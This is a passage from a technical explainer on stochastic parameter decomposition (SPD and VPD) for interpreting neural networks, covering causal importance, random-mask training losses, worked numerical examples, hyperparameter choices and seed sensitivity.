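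Different values of g can meet this requirement. Setting every g to 1 always does, because the box shrinks to a point and the output cannot change. SPD therefore adds the importance-minimality loss, which sums gᵖ over all subcomponents for some power p and so favours the smallest values that still meet the requirement. The output also only has to stay approximately the same, so if removing a subcomponent changes it by 1%, that subcomponent's importance could end up near 0 or near 1, depending on how heavily the researcher weights accuracy against small importances.

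### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

A simpler test would remove all the subcomponents with an importance of 0 together and check whether the output changes. That tests only one corner of the box of allowed masks, so a decomposition can pass and still fail elsewhere in the box.

Cancellation is one way this can happen. In the earlier example, where two pieces add +1 and −1 to the same output, the simpler test would let both have an importance of 0. Under the definition, both importances must be at least 0.95 to keep the error within 0.05 for every allowed pair of masks. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues count both pieces of such a pair as important in the VPD paper.

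Partly removing a subcomponent can also change the output when removing it completely does not. Suppose its mask m feeds two neurons, and the output is ReLU(m) − 2 · ReLU(m − ½). At m = 1 this is 1 − 1 = 0, and at m = 0 it is also 0, so deleting the subcomponent changes nothing. Between those values the output is positive, reaching ½ at m = ½, so the definition gives the subcomponent an importance of 1.

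The two tests can produce very different results on a real model. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind one prediction of a closing bracket. They found that 14 were enough with every mask set exactly to g, but they kept 158 when they also tested worst-case masks. The second search used half the sparsity penalty, which may explain some of the gap.

The stricter requirement also allows explanations of single inputs to be combined. Suppose one input needs subcomponents A and B, and another needs B and C. A network containing just A, B and C should give the right output on both inputs, because C is optional on the first and A is optional on the second. If only joint removal were tested, C might spoil the output on the first input when present.

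### Redundant parts

The definition is less clear-cut when two parts of a network can replace each other, as in the earlier example of two components that each hold a weight of 1. The output can be written as min(1, a + b), where the subcomponents a and b each contribute 1.

With masks, the output is min(1, m_a + m_b), which stays at 1 as long as the masks add up to at least 1. The lowest allowed masks are g_a and g_b, so the definition requires

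g_a + g_b ≥ 1

This permits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and many other pairs. The importance-minimality loss has to choose among them, and its choice depends on p:

| p | Penalty for (0.5, 0.5) | Penalty for (1, 0) | Favoured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Equal split |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No preference |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | One part only |

The value of p affects what a researcher concludes about the network. With ten interchangeable parts and p = 2, each part gets an importance of 0.1 and all ten count as active. With p below 1, one part gets an importance of 1 and the other nine get 0. The choice of part is arbitrary, so a part with an importance of 0 may still be able to do the job.

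Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1 or p = 2 for SPD's toy models. VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because the penalty is easier to optimise when p is large and closer to a count of the active subcomponents when p is small. When training is 62.5% complete, p passes 1, and the penalty switches from favouring importance shared between redundant parts to favouring importance concentrated in one of them.

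### Importance without dependence

In the philosophical literature going back to David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. By this standard, the output min(1, a + b) depends on neither a nor b alone, but their causal importances must still add up to at least 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out a similar mismatch in networks that show self-repair, where other parts compensate when a part that was in use is removed. A subcomponent can then be causally important for an output even though the output does not depend on it.

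For example, suppose P adds 1 to the output and a backup, Q, supplies whatever is missing. With masks, the output is m_P + m_Q · (1 − m_P). In the intact network, P supplies the full 1 and Q adds nothing, but if P is removed, Q supplies the full 1. The output falls short of 1 by (1 − m_P) · (1 − m_Q), so it is correct for all allowed masks only if g_P or g_Q is 1.

Setting g_P = 1 and g_Q = 0 matches what the intact network does. But g_P = 0 and g_Q = 1 also satisfies the definition, and both choices have a penalty of 1 for any p. The definition therefore guarantees that either P or its backup counts as important, but not necessarily the one the intact network uses. If the backup takes two subcomponents to implement, labelling it as important gives a penalty of 2, so minimising the penalty selects P.

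Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers and kept its definition of importance. They caution that ablations are not truly causal, because the parts of a model interact. They also describe a case in attention where an importance of 0 is easy to misread. If every subcomponent of the query and key matrices has an importance of 0, they can all be removed, which makes the raw attention scores 0 and the softmax spread attention evenly. The attention head still averages information from all the tokens it can attend to, so an importance of 0 means that setting those weights to zero is harmless, not that the layer does nothing.

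### One small predictor for each subcomponent

Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a causal importance function to predict it. In the SPD paper this function is a set of small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks made of layers of neurons. Each subcomponent has its own MLP, and the prediction works as follows:

1. Run the target model on the input without ablating anything, and record the vector that enters each weight matrix.
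2. For each subcomponent, compute its inner activation h, the dot product of its row V with that vector.
3. Feed h into the subcomponent's MLP, which has one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, and outputs a single number z.
4. Clip z to the range from 0 to 1 to get g.

Each hidden neuron has one incoming weight, one bias and one outgoing weight, and the output has its own bias, so each MLP has 3 × 16 + 1 = 49 parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues used 128 hidden neurons, or 385 parameters, for their three-layer toy network.

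In the earlier three-colour example, where h is the reading for a colour, the MLP needs only h as input. When h is positive for the red subcomponent, removing the subcomponent lowers the red output by h, so g should be 1. When h is zero or negative, the output is zero with or without the subcomponent, so g should be 0. The MLP therefore only has to learn a step at h = 0, which it can approximate with a steep slope.

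SPD trains these MLPs together with the subcomponents, using random masks.

### Clipping the prediction without blocking learning

The clipping function in the last step, called a hard sigmoid, outputs 0 for any z below 0, 1 for any z above 1, and z itself in between. It can therefore give a subcomponent an importance of exactly 0, whereas an ordinary sigmoid only approaches 0 and 1, and still gives about 0.007 at z = −5.

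However, the hard sigmoid's gradient is zero outside this range. Suppose a subcomponent is needed on some input, but the subcomponent's MLP outputs z = −0.5. Then g is 0 and a small change in z leaves it at 0, so gradient descent gets no signal to correct the mistake.

SPD avoids this with two "leaky" variants, each of which replaces one of the flat regions with a slope of 0.01:

- **Lower-leaky**, for computing the masks. Below 0 it outputs 0.01z, so z = −0.5 gives −0.005. If the network needs the subcomponent, the reconstruction loss can raise z again.
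- **Upper-leaky**, for computing the importance-minimality loss. Above 1 it outputs 1 + 0.01(z − 1), so z = 1.5 gives 1.005. The penalty can then lower z if it is too high.

The masks can therefore fall slightly below 0 but never rise above 1. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that scaling an unused subcomponent below 0 usually does no harm, whereas scaling a needed one above 1 would change the output.

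Bushnaq and colleagues report in the VPD paper that the negative masks made training unstable. For negative z, VPD's lower-leaky function outputs exactly 0, but during training it passes back a gradient as if the slope were 0.01. It does this only when the update would raise z, because z could otherwise drift downwards without limit. The change largely fixed an error in one of SPD's toy experiments, where a high importance penalty had split a single mechanism into too many subcomponents.

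### What a single number leaves out

An MLP that takes in only h outputs the same importance for every input with the same h, even when the correct importances differ. Suppose that in the min(1, a + b) example, some inputs contain only a, some only b, and some both. When only a is present, g_a has to be 1. When both are present, one of them could have an importance of 0. But h for a is the same in both cases, so its MLP has to output 1 in both to avoid errors. The same is true of b, so on inputs that contain both, the importances add up to 2 where 1 would be enough.

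The definition still holds in this case, but the decomposition overstates how much of the network the input uses. If one of the cases is rare, training may instead produce a lower value of g, which occasionally causes an error.

Whether a subcomponent matters can also depend on later layers, which may discard its output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that without this information, SPD might keep some subcomponents active unnecessarily. They suggested giving each MLP the inner activations of all the subcomponents, or information from throughout the network.

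In text, a subcomponent's importance at one token can also depend on other tokens. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". For the prediction at "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. If both have the same internal representation, separate MLPs must give them the same importance, even if the attention layer uses one much more than the other.

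In a model such as GPT-2, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "bank" contains no information about whether "manager" comes later. A larger MLP would not help, because its input lacks that information.

### Predictors that use more of the network

To solve this problem, Christensen and Smith placed an attention network with one layer and one head in front of the MLPs. It gathers information from across the sequence and combines it with the token's own vector, and each subcomponent's MLP then predicts g from the result. The attention network also learns to represent the positions of tokens, so two identical tokens can get different importances. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that this takes more computation than the original design.

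VPD goes further and replaces all the separate MLPs with one transformer. For the 24 matrices of its language model, the prediction at each token works like this:

1. Take the vectors that enter all 24 matrices, rescale each one to a standard size, and join them into a single vector of 27,648 numbers.
2. Reduce this to 2,048 numbers with a learned matrix.
3. Pass the result through eight transformer layers, which exchange information between tokens.
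4. Output 38,912 numbers, one for each subcomponent, and clip them to get the causal importances.

Attention in this transformer runs in both directions, so the predicted importance of a subcomponent at "bank" can depend on "manager". The input also includes activations from every layer, so predictions for early matrices can use activations from later ones. This design requires about 14,000 parameters per subcomponent instead of 49. Bushnaq and colleagues used several kinds of MLP in earlier versions, including shared ones. They describe the transformer as relatively simple for its task and suspect that a more sophisticated design would predict importance more accurately.

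They also suggest changing what the function predicts. Most importances currently end up close to 0 or 1, although the real effects of subcomponents vary continuously. The function could instead predict the point at which each subcomponent should drop out as the researcher accepts more error in return for a shorter description. A single decomposition could then provide both a rough and a more detailed account of a forward pass.

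### Can a powerful predictor invent structure?

VPD's predictor has eight times as many weights as the model it helps to explain, so it might be performing some of the computation attributed to the model. A similar concern applies to sparse autoencoders. If only a very complicated function can find a feature in the activations, it is doubtful that the network represents that feature. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that SPD differs in this respect and should, in theory, work with any method of predicting causal importance.

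The objection would be correct if SPD set the masks equal to g. For example, a layer that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged has a correct decomposition into two subcomponents, one for each dimension, and an input at 45 degrees needs both. A spurious decomposition could have four subcomponents, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each copying only the part of the input along its own direction, plus a remainder that makes the sum match the original weights. If every input lies along one of these four directions, the predictor can turn on the matching subcomponent and turn off the rest. The output is then exact and each input needs only one subcomponent, but the predictor is what identifies the direction.

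SPD's definition rules this out because the other subcomponents may also be on. For the input (1, 0), the subcomponent at 0 degrees correctly produces (1, 0). Turning on the one at 45 degrees as well adds (½, ½) and makes the output (1.5, 0.5), so its importance on this input cannot be 0.

The same reasoning works for any predictor. Whatever values of g it outputs, the box of allowed masks includes the point where every mask is 1, at which the network is the sum of its subcomponents and the predictor has no influence. If the output is the same throughout the box, the predictor cannot be contributing to it. A more powerful predictor can only find more ablations that really are harmless.

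This defence depends on how well training enforces the definition. Bushnaq and colleagues found that adding the case where masks equal g to the training loss made it trivial to get almost perfect reconstruction with those masks. They warn that such a result would not show that the decomposition captures more of the model's computation. Christensen and Smith included this loss alongside the random masks because it gives a less noisy signal and helps training converge. Their low error on that measure is therefore weak evidence that their decomposition is right. Random masks are a better check, but they only sample the box, so VPD also searches for the worst masks.

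Even an accurate prediction may be hard to interpret. In the colour example, the rule for using the red subcomponent is simply that h is positive. VPD's transformer can predict that a subcomponent matters on a particular token, but it gives no comparable rule, so researchers still have to work out the reason from the target model.

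## Training with random masks

At each training step, SPD ablates subcomponents by random amounts, within limits set by their predicted importances, and compares the output with the target model's. Bushnaq and colleagues first used an early version of this comparison only to check trained decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, suggested training on it directly.

### One training step

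The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) can serve as a network with a single layer. Suppose training has already found the right subcomponents, with U₁ = (2, 0), V₁ = (1, 0), U₂ = (0, 3) and V₂ = (0, 1), but still predicts their importances badly. On the input (1, 0), a training step then goes like this:

1. Run the target model. Record its output, (2, 0), and the vector that enters each weight matrix, which here is just the input.
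2. Compute the faithfulness loss from the weights. It is 0, because the two subcomponents add up to the matrix.
3. Multiply each row V by the recorded vector to get the inner activations, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.
4. Feed each inner activation into its MLP to predict the importances, say g₁ = 0.8 and g₂ = 0.1. With p = 1, the importance-minimality loss is 0.9.
5. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, say 0.5 both times. The masks, g + (1 − g) · r, are 0.9 and 0.55.
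6. Run the network with the masked subcomponents in place of the original weights. The output is (1.8, 0), and its squared errors add up to 0.04.
7. Run the network again for each matrix in turn, masking only that matrix. (With one matrix, this repeats the previous run.)
8. Add up the losses and use their gradients to adjust the columns U, the rows V and the MLPs.

Each step covers a batch of inputs, and every input gets its own random numbers. For its smallest toy model, the SPD paper uses 20 subcomponents per matrix and a batch of 4,096 inputs, so each step draws 81,920 random numbers per matrix.

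The importances depend on activations from the intact target model, but in a deeper network, masking early matrices changes the vectors that later matrices receive. The masked output must still match the target model's, so training also penalises decompositions in which small early errors grow through later layers.

### The four losses

The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the two outputs when every matrix is masked:

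L_stochastic = (1/S) · Σₛ D( f(x | W′(r⁽ˢ⁾)), f(x | W) )

Here f(x | W) is the target model's output on input x, W′(r⁽ˢ⁾) is the set of masked matrices for random draw s, and S is the number of draws. D measures the difference between the target and masked models' outputs. It is the mean squared error for the toy models and usually the KL divergence for language models. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

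As the number of draws grows, this loss approaches the average error over the whole box of allowed masks. The definition of causal importance is stricter, requiring a small error everywhere in the box. An average of exactly zero would guarantee this because errors cannot be negative, but a small positive average would not, because a large error in a small corner of the box barely raises the average.

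The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others intact. For a network with L matrices,

L_layerwise = (1/(L·S)) · Σₗ Σₛ D( f(x | W¹, …, W′ˡ(r⁽ˢ⁾), …, Wᴸ), f(x | W) )

D still compares the final outputs, even though only one matrix is masked. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss because masking all the matrices at once gives noisy gradients. If two matrices each add a random error to the output, the gradient for the first depends on both errors. Masking only the first matrix removes the noise from the second.

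The layerwise loss isn't enough by itself, because it cannot detect parts in different matrices that can replace each other. Suppose that a and b in the earlier example, min(1, a + b), are in different matrices, and that either can supply the full output. If both have an importance of 0, every layerwise test succeeds, because the unmasked part supplies whatever is missing. When both are masked, the output is too low whenever the two masks add up to less than 1, which happens in half of all draws. The squared error averages 1/12 over all draws, so the loss that masks everything at once penalises this mistake. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on both losses worked better than training on either one, which they attribute to the greater variety of ablations.

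In the formula for the layerwise loss, the unmasked matrices keep the target model's weights, but in the published pseudocode they are the sums of their subcomponents, with every mask set to 1. The two versions are equivalent once the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

The importance-minimality loss is a sum over every subcomponent c of every matrix l:

L_importance = Σₗ Σ_c |g_c^l|ᵖ

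The complete objective adds the faithfulness loss, which keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights:

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

The coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ set the balance between accurate outputs and small importances. For their small transformer, Christensen and Smith weighted the two random-mask losses equally and gave half that weight to the extra loss in which the masks equal g.

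### How gradients reach the importances

Gradient descent can only adjust g if the loss changes smoothly with it. Drawing a mask directly from the range g to 1 doesn't show how the mask would change if g were slightly different. SPD therefore draws r from the fixed range 0 to 1 and computes the mask as g + (1 − g) · r. The distribution of masks is the same, but for a given r the mask is a function of g with slope 1 − r. This is the reparametrisation trick, which Kingma and Welling used in 2013 to train variational autoencoders, a kind of generative model.

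In the step above, the first output was 1.8 instead of 2. The squared error falls at a rate of 0.8 as the first mask rises. With r = 0.5, the mask rises half as fast as g₁, so the error falls at a rate of 0.4 as g₁ rises. If β₃ is below 0.4 (with β₁ = 1 and the layerwise loss left out), the reconstruction loss outweighs the penalty and g₁ rises. The second subcomponent produces nothing on this input, so its mask does not affect the error. Only the penalty acts on g₂, which falls towards 0.

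The same calculation shows how small an effect can be before training ignores it. Suppose removing a subcomponent changes one output by s and its mask scales this effect proportionally. The error is then s · (1 − g) · (1 − r), and its average square over all draws is s² · (1 − g)² / 3. With β₁ = 1 and p = 1, adding the penalty β₃g gives a minimum at

g = 1 − 1.5 · β₃ / s²

or at g = 0 if this is negative. For β₃ = 0.02, an effect of size 1 gets an importance of 0.97, and any effect below about 0.17 gets an importance of 0. With p = 2 there is no such cutoff. The minimum is at s² / (s² + 3β₃), so an effect of size 0.1 gets an importance of about 0.14, where p = 1 would have given it 0. A researcher who counts every subcomponent with a nonzero importance as active would therefore get different counts for the same network.

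These figures assume that subcomponents affect the output independently. They still show that a subcomponent labeled "unimportant" in a trained decomposition may have some effect, but one too small to be worth the penalty.

### Why subcomponents with zero importance keep learning

When g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent is still partly on in almost every draw. This matters for training U and V. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, the gradient with respect to the column U is

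m · h · δ

and the gradient for V also contains the factor m. If SPD used g itself as the mask, both gradients would be zero at g = 0, and the reconstruction loss could not correct an inactive subcomponent. That is the difficulty APD had with components outside the top k. With random masks m is positive, so U and V keep learning as long as the subcomponent has some effect on the output.

The gradient for the mask is h · (U · δ), which does not contain m, so it can raise an importance that is wrongly 0. The effect is weak because the leaky clipping described earlier passes on only 1% of this gradient.

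Training with random masks also shrinks subcomponents that the network does not need. If such a subcomponent still affects the output, random masks turn its contribution into noise, which training can reduce by making U or V smaller. The faithfulness loss allows this if other subcomponents make up the difference in the sum. This is probably why the 15 leftover subcomponents, out of 20, shrank to almost nothing in the smallest toy model. A penalty on importance would not have shrunk them by itself, because it does not depend on the size of the weights once g is 0.

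### Why g is not used as the mask

The previous section described how a network that copies its input could get a spurious decomposition with one subcomponent for each common direction. A numerical example can show which of SPD's losses would penalize that decomposition.

Let the target model be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with inputs of length 1 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, all equally common. The cheating decomposition has six subcomponents:

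- subcomponents 1 to 4 copy the part of the input along 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees respectively;
- subcomponent 5 subtracts the first coordinate of the input;
- subcomponent 6 subtracts the second coordinate.

Two perpendicular copying pieces add up to the identity, so subcomponents 1 to 4 add up to twice the identity. Subcomponents 5 and 6 add up to minus the identity. All six therefore add up to the identity, which is the target matrix, so the faithfulness loss is 0.

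For each input, the predictor gives an importance of 1 to the subcomponent that matches the input's direction and 0 to the other five. On the input (1, 0), subcomponent 1 produces (1, 0), so the output is exact when the other masks are all 0. When the other masks are all 1, the six subcomponents add up to the original matrix and the output is again exact, so testing only these two cases would reveal no error.

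With random masks, subcomponents 2 and 4 contribute (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), scaled by r₂ and r₄. Subcomponent 5 contributes (−1, 0), scaled by r₅, while 3 and 6 contribute nothing. The output is therefore

(1 + 0.5r₂ + 0.5r₄ − r₅, 0.5r₂ − 0.5r₄)

Both coordinates are correct on average, since the mean of each r is 0.5. But each r has a variance of 1/12, so the first coordinate has a variance of (0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/12 = 1/8 and the second has a variance of (0.25 + 0.25)/12 = 1/24. The expected squared error, summed over the two outputs, is 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6. The other three directions give the same result. (The worst choice of masks would give an error of 1.)

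The true decomposition has just two subcomponents, which copy the parts of the input along two perpendicular directions. Suppose these directions are 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, so that every input needs both. The two decompositions then compare as follows:

| Decomposition | Error with masks equal to g | Expected error with random masks | Total importance per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, two subcomponents | 0 | 0 | 2 |
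| Cheating, six subcomponents | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |

If the masks equalled g, both decompositions would reproduce the output perfectly, and the cheating one would have the lower loss whatever the coefficients, because its total importance is half as large. With random masks and only the all-masked reconstruction loss, the cheating decomposition has a loss of β₁/6 + β₃ and the true one has a loss of 2β₃, so the true one has the lower loss if β₃ is less than β₁/6. This holds for any p, because all the importances are 0 or 1.

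The exact threshold depends on the directions of the true subcomponents and on how the error is combined across outputs. If the two true subcomponents lie along 0 and 90 degrees, inputs in those directions need only one of them, so the average importance drops to 1.5 and the threshold rises to a third. The calculation above sums the error over the two outputs, so averaging it instead would halve both thresholds.

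The comparison also covers only two of the possible decompositions, and the cheating one is unstable. Suppose training shrinks subcomponents 2, 4, 5 and 6 by 10%. These four add up to zero, so the total is still the identity. The expected error falls from 0.167 to 0.135 for inputs at 0 and 90 degrees, and to about 0.153 for the other two directions, while the importances stay the same. This change lowers the total loss for any β₃, so gradient descent would not stop at the exact cheating decomposition even above the threshold. With a penalty that high, it would more likely reach a compromise that resembles neither decomposition.

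Bushnaq and colleagues claim more generally that any β₃ above zero should make the desired decomposition the best one in an ideal case, where batches and rounding add no noise and inactive mechanisms have no effect. In the copying network, for example, the true decomposition has no reconstruction error, so a small penalty adds little to its loss, while every decomposition that relies on the predictor to do part of the computation has an error that a lower penalty cannot offset. Real networks don't meet the conditions of the ideal case, because inactive mechanisms in superposition still cause small errors.

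Fully random on-or-off masks would also expose the cheating decomposition. If each of the five unneeded subcomponents were on or off with equal probability, the expected error would be 1/2, three times as high. But on-or-off masks never partially remove a subcomponent, and a mask that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no useful gradient with respect to g.

### A method that drops random masks

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) took the opposite approach in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their method, ASPD, also splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, but it learns a sparse set of features from the network's activations and uses each feature to switch one piece on or off. Each piece is either fully on or absent at a given token, so the switch is the mask. Training compares the output of the selected pieces with the output of the original matrix, without running the rest of the network. They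 also tried the VPD losses for parameter faithfulness and ablation, but left them out after finding mixed or negative effects.

This makes training simpler, and Cao and colleagues applied it to a matrix from an 8-billion-parameter model, far larger than anything in the SPD or VPD papers. But the cheating decomposition of the copying network would satisfy their objective. The four directional pieces reproduce the output exactly with one piece per input, and without a faithfulness loss, subcomponents 5 and 6 are not needed. Cao and colleagues argue that tying each piece to an activation feature narrows down the possible decompositions. In the copying network, though, the four directions are exactly the features a sparse method would find, so this restriction would favour the wrong decomposition.

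Part of the paper's evidence comes from asking a language model whether the inputs that activate a piece have something in common. The cheating pieces would do well on this test, since each responds to only one kind of input. The paper's weight-editing experiments are more relevant, because an edit changes what the network computes. Readable pieces can still help find where a network handles a topic, even if the network does not compute with them separately.

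### How many draws are needed

One draw per step is enough, and in the VPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues report that training behaves similarly with more draws. Each step is noisy, but the noise averages out over many inputs and steps. The run on the smallest toy model lasted 40,000 steps with 4,096 inputs each, so it used about 164 million random combinations of masks.

When there are many subcomponents, random draws still cover the allowed masks very unevenly. In the language model from the VPD paper, about 9,770 of the alive subcomponents have an importance of 0 on a typical token. Their masks are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so their average is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51 (its standard deviation is about 0.003). Random masks will almost never switch off most of these subcomponents together, or leave on only those that push the output in one direction.

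This may explain why this language model predicts text worse with every mask set to g than with random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the small remainders that complete the weights and measured a prediction loss of 2.99 with every mask set to g and 2.84 with random masks, compared with 2.71 for the target model. Setting every mask to g should be harmless if the importances are right. But if many subcomponents have small effects that the decomposition wrongly treats as zero, random masks leave about half of each effect in place, while masks equal to g remove nearly all of it. The error can therefore be low under random masks but noticeable in a corner of the box.

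### Why splitting a subcomponent does not lower the penalty

SPD used p = 2 for most of its toy models, whereas sparse autoencoders normally penalize activations with p between 0 and 1. In an autoencoder, p = 2 would favor many weak features over one strong one. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1. Replacing it with two identical features, each with an activation of 0.5, leaves the reconstruction the same but lowers the penalty from 1 to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With n copies, the penalty falls to 1/n.

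Splitting a subcomponent in SPD changes the size of the weights, but the penalty depends on the importances. Suppose a subcomponent contributes 1 to the output, and training replaces it with two copies of half the size. Removing either copy lowers the output by 0.5, so the network still needs both, and each must have an importance near 1. The total penalty therefore rises from about 1 to about 2. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this is why their penalty works even with p above 1.

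Splitting a needed subcomponent in half increases the loss even if each half has a lower importance. With β₁ = 1, β₃ = 0.01 and p = 2, the lowest achievable total of reconstruction error and penalty nearly doubles, from about 0.0097 for the single subcomponent to about 0.0187 for the two halves. (This again leaves out the layerwise loss.) The importances at these minimums are about 0.97 for the single subcomponent and 0.94 for each half.

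The argument depends on the network needing both halves, so it does not apply to redundant parts such as those in min(1, a + b), where p = 2 favours an equal split. But such parts already exist in the target model, and the faithfulness loss prevents training from adding spare copies without subtracting the same weights elsewhere. Random masks would also apply to any subtracted copy, as they did to subcomponents 5 and 6 in the copying network.

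When the two parts are used on different inputs, as with the earlier subcomponent that drives two ReLU neurons, splitting leaves the penalty unchanged. VPD adds a frequency-minimality loss to encourage such splits. For each subcomponent, let n be the sum of gᵖ over all N tokens in a batch, which is simply the number of tokens that need it when the importances are 0 or 1. The extra loss is then

(n / N) · log₂(1 + n)

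summed over all subcomponents. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, a subcomponent that half of the tokens need costs 0.5 × 14 = 7. Two subcomponents that a quarter of the tokens need each cost 0.25 × 13 = 3.25, or 6.5 together, so the split becomes slightly cheaper. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form mainly by trial and error. They also offer a rationale based on description length: errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more tokens, so describing it accurately enough takes more bits.

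## Choosing settings and recognising a failed run

SPD has five settings of its own: the coefficients β₁ and β₂ for the two random-mask losses, the coefficient β₃ for the importance-minimality loss, the power p, and the number of mask samples per step. The user also chooses the learning rate, the number of training steps, and the number of subcomponents per matrix, C. Bushnaq and colleagues kept β₁ and β₂ at 1 for every toy model and drew one mask sample per step, which leaves β₃ as the main coefficient to tune.

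| Toy model | β₃ | p | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.003 | 1 | 0.001 | 40,000 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.001 | 40,000 |
| One layer, 100 features | 0.00001 | 2 | 0.002 | 30,000 |
| Two layers, 100 features | 0.00001 | 2 | 0.001 | 50,000 |
| Three layers, 102 features | 0.000005 | 2 | 0.001 | 200,000 |

The first two rows also apply to versions of those models with an extra identity matrix. C was 20 for the five-feature model and 100, 400 and 500 for the one-, two- and three-layer networks, respectively. The three-layer run had converged after about 70,000 steps, so training could have stopped much earlier. The authors expected many values of p to give similar results on the superposition models.

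β₃ varies by a factor of 600 across the table, so a value that works for one model may be useless for another. Part of the variation probably comes from how the error is measured. If the mean squared error averages over outputs, a mistake in one output counts for a fifth in the model with five outputs and for a hundredth in a model with 100. The same β₃ is then 20 times stricter in the larger model. Correcting for this narrows the range from a factor of 600 to about 30.

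### When the importance coefficient is wrong

To see what a bad value of β₃ does, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer network with five values. They then fed in one feature at a time and recorded the importance of every subcomponent.

At the best value, each subcomponent of the matrix that feeds the neurons was important for one feature. The 50 subcomponents described earlier, in the matrix that reads from the neurons, did not line up with features, but this is harmless because they act as one mechanism.

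When β₃ was too low, several subcomponents of the first matrix became important for the same feature. When β₃ was too high, importances that should have been 1 were far lower, and the reconstruction losses rose. The second matrix also split into roughly one subcomponent per feature, and many of these had small importances for other features.

The formula from the previous section helps to explain the changes in importance. With p = 2 and an error averaged over 100 outputs, a subcomponent that changes one output by s gets an importance of

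g = s² / (s² + 300β₃)

This again leaves out the layerwise loss and assumes that subcomponents act independently. The following values come from the formula, not from the published runs:

| β₃ | Importance of a needed piece (s = 1) | Importance of a piece with a slight effect (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

At the lowest value, even slight interference from another feature's subcomponent looks important. At the highest, the needed subcomponent's importance drops to 0.77, so random masks can remove up to 23% of that subcomponent. The average squared error on its output rises from about 0.000003 at the middle value to about 0.018 at the highest.

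A user could easily mistake the split into one piece per feature for success. APD had produced much the same result for this matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure at first whether the matrix held one mechanism or 100. Low importances and a high reconstruction error are better warning signs, because the split depends partly on the code. It largely disappeared once masks could no longer fall below zero.

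### Checking a finished run

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks, which a user could run in this order:

1. Set every mask to 1. The network should perform as well as the target model. If it doesn't, the subcomponents do not add up closely enough to the original weights, and the remaining checks mean little.
2. Use random masks, and compare the error with what interference from inactive mechanisms could plausibly cause.
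3. Look at the importances. At least some should equal 1 on most inputs. If they don't, β₃ is probably too high.
4. Look for mechanisms that you already know. If you know of none, plant one.

The second check requires an estimate of the interference. Suppose 99 inactive subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, some up and some down at random. Random masks remove part of each shift, which gives an average squared error of 99 × 0.01² / 3, or about 0.0033. A measured error near this size is acceptable, but an error of 0.03 would suggest that the masks are removing something the network needs.

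For a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest expressing the loss in performance as an amount of training. Under random masks, VPD's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84. They report in the VPD paper that the target model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training, so the rise is less minor than it sounds.

Few mechanisms in language models are known. One example is the matrix that converts tokens to vectors, where each token in the vocabulary should have its own mechanism. VPD does not decompose that matrix, so its users need another test. They could insert an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into a layer. This does not affect the model's output, and a correct decomposition would find a single mechanism with as many subcomponents as the layer has dimensions, all important on nearly every input.

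If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, a decomposition in which every importance is 1 can pass most of these checks without explaining anything. The user therefore also has to count the active subcomponents. The VPD paper recommends comparing this number, L0, with the rank of the original matrices. In its main run, an average of about 9 subcomponents per matrix were active on each token, while the matrices have ranks of up to 768.

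### Sensitivity to random seeds

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the decomposition of the basic superposition models was the same across seeds, but the results for the networks with two and three layers varied. They suggested unlucky starting values as a possible cause and left the question for future work. They did not report how often a run failed.

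In the two-layer result, the subcomponents' contributions to the neurons were also systematically a little too large, which did not happen with one or three layers. The paper does not explain this, but suggests that poor settings might be responsible.

These problems weaken the paper's claim that SPD is robust to its settings. SPD improves on APD, as described earlier, but the published sweep covers only β₃ on the one-layer network, where the paper reports no seed problem. On the deeper networks, a single failed run isn't enough to tell whether the settings or the seed caused the failure.

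Suppose a good setting succeeds with 60% of seeds and a bad one with 20%. If a researcher tries each setting once, both runs succeed or both fail 44% of the time, and the bad setting looks better 8% of the time. Each promising setting therefore needs several runs, which increases the compute needed for tuning.

For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD runs that differed only in their seeds. They matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. During training, the average rose from 0.13 to 0.48 for the columns U, from 0.13 to 0.52 for the rows V, and from 0.01 to 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. The runs therefore find some of the same structure, but much of it differs.

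Transcoders scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, but only 0.44 when trained to reproduce the model's final output, as VPD is. The training objective may explain much of the inconsistency, since many different sets of parts can produce the same output.

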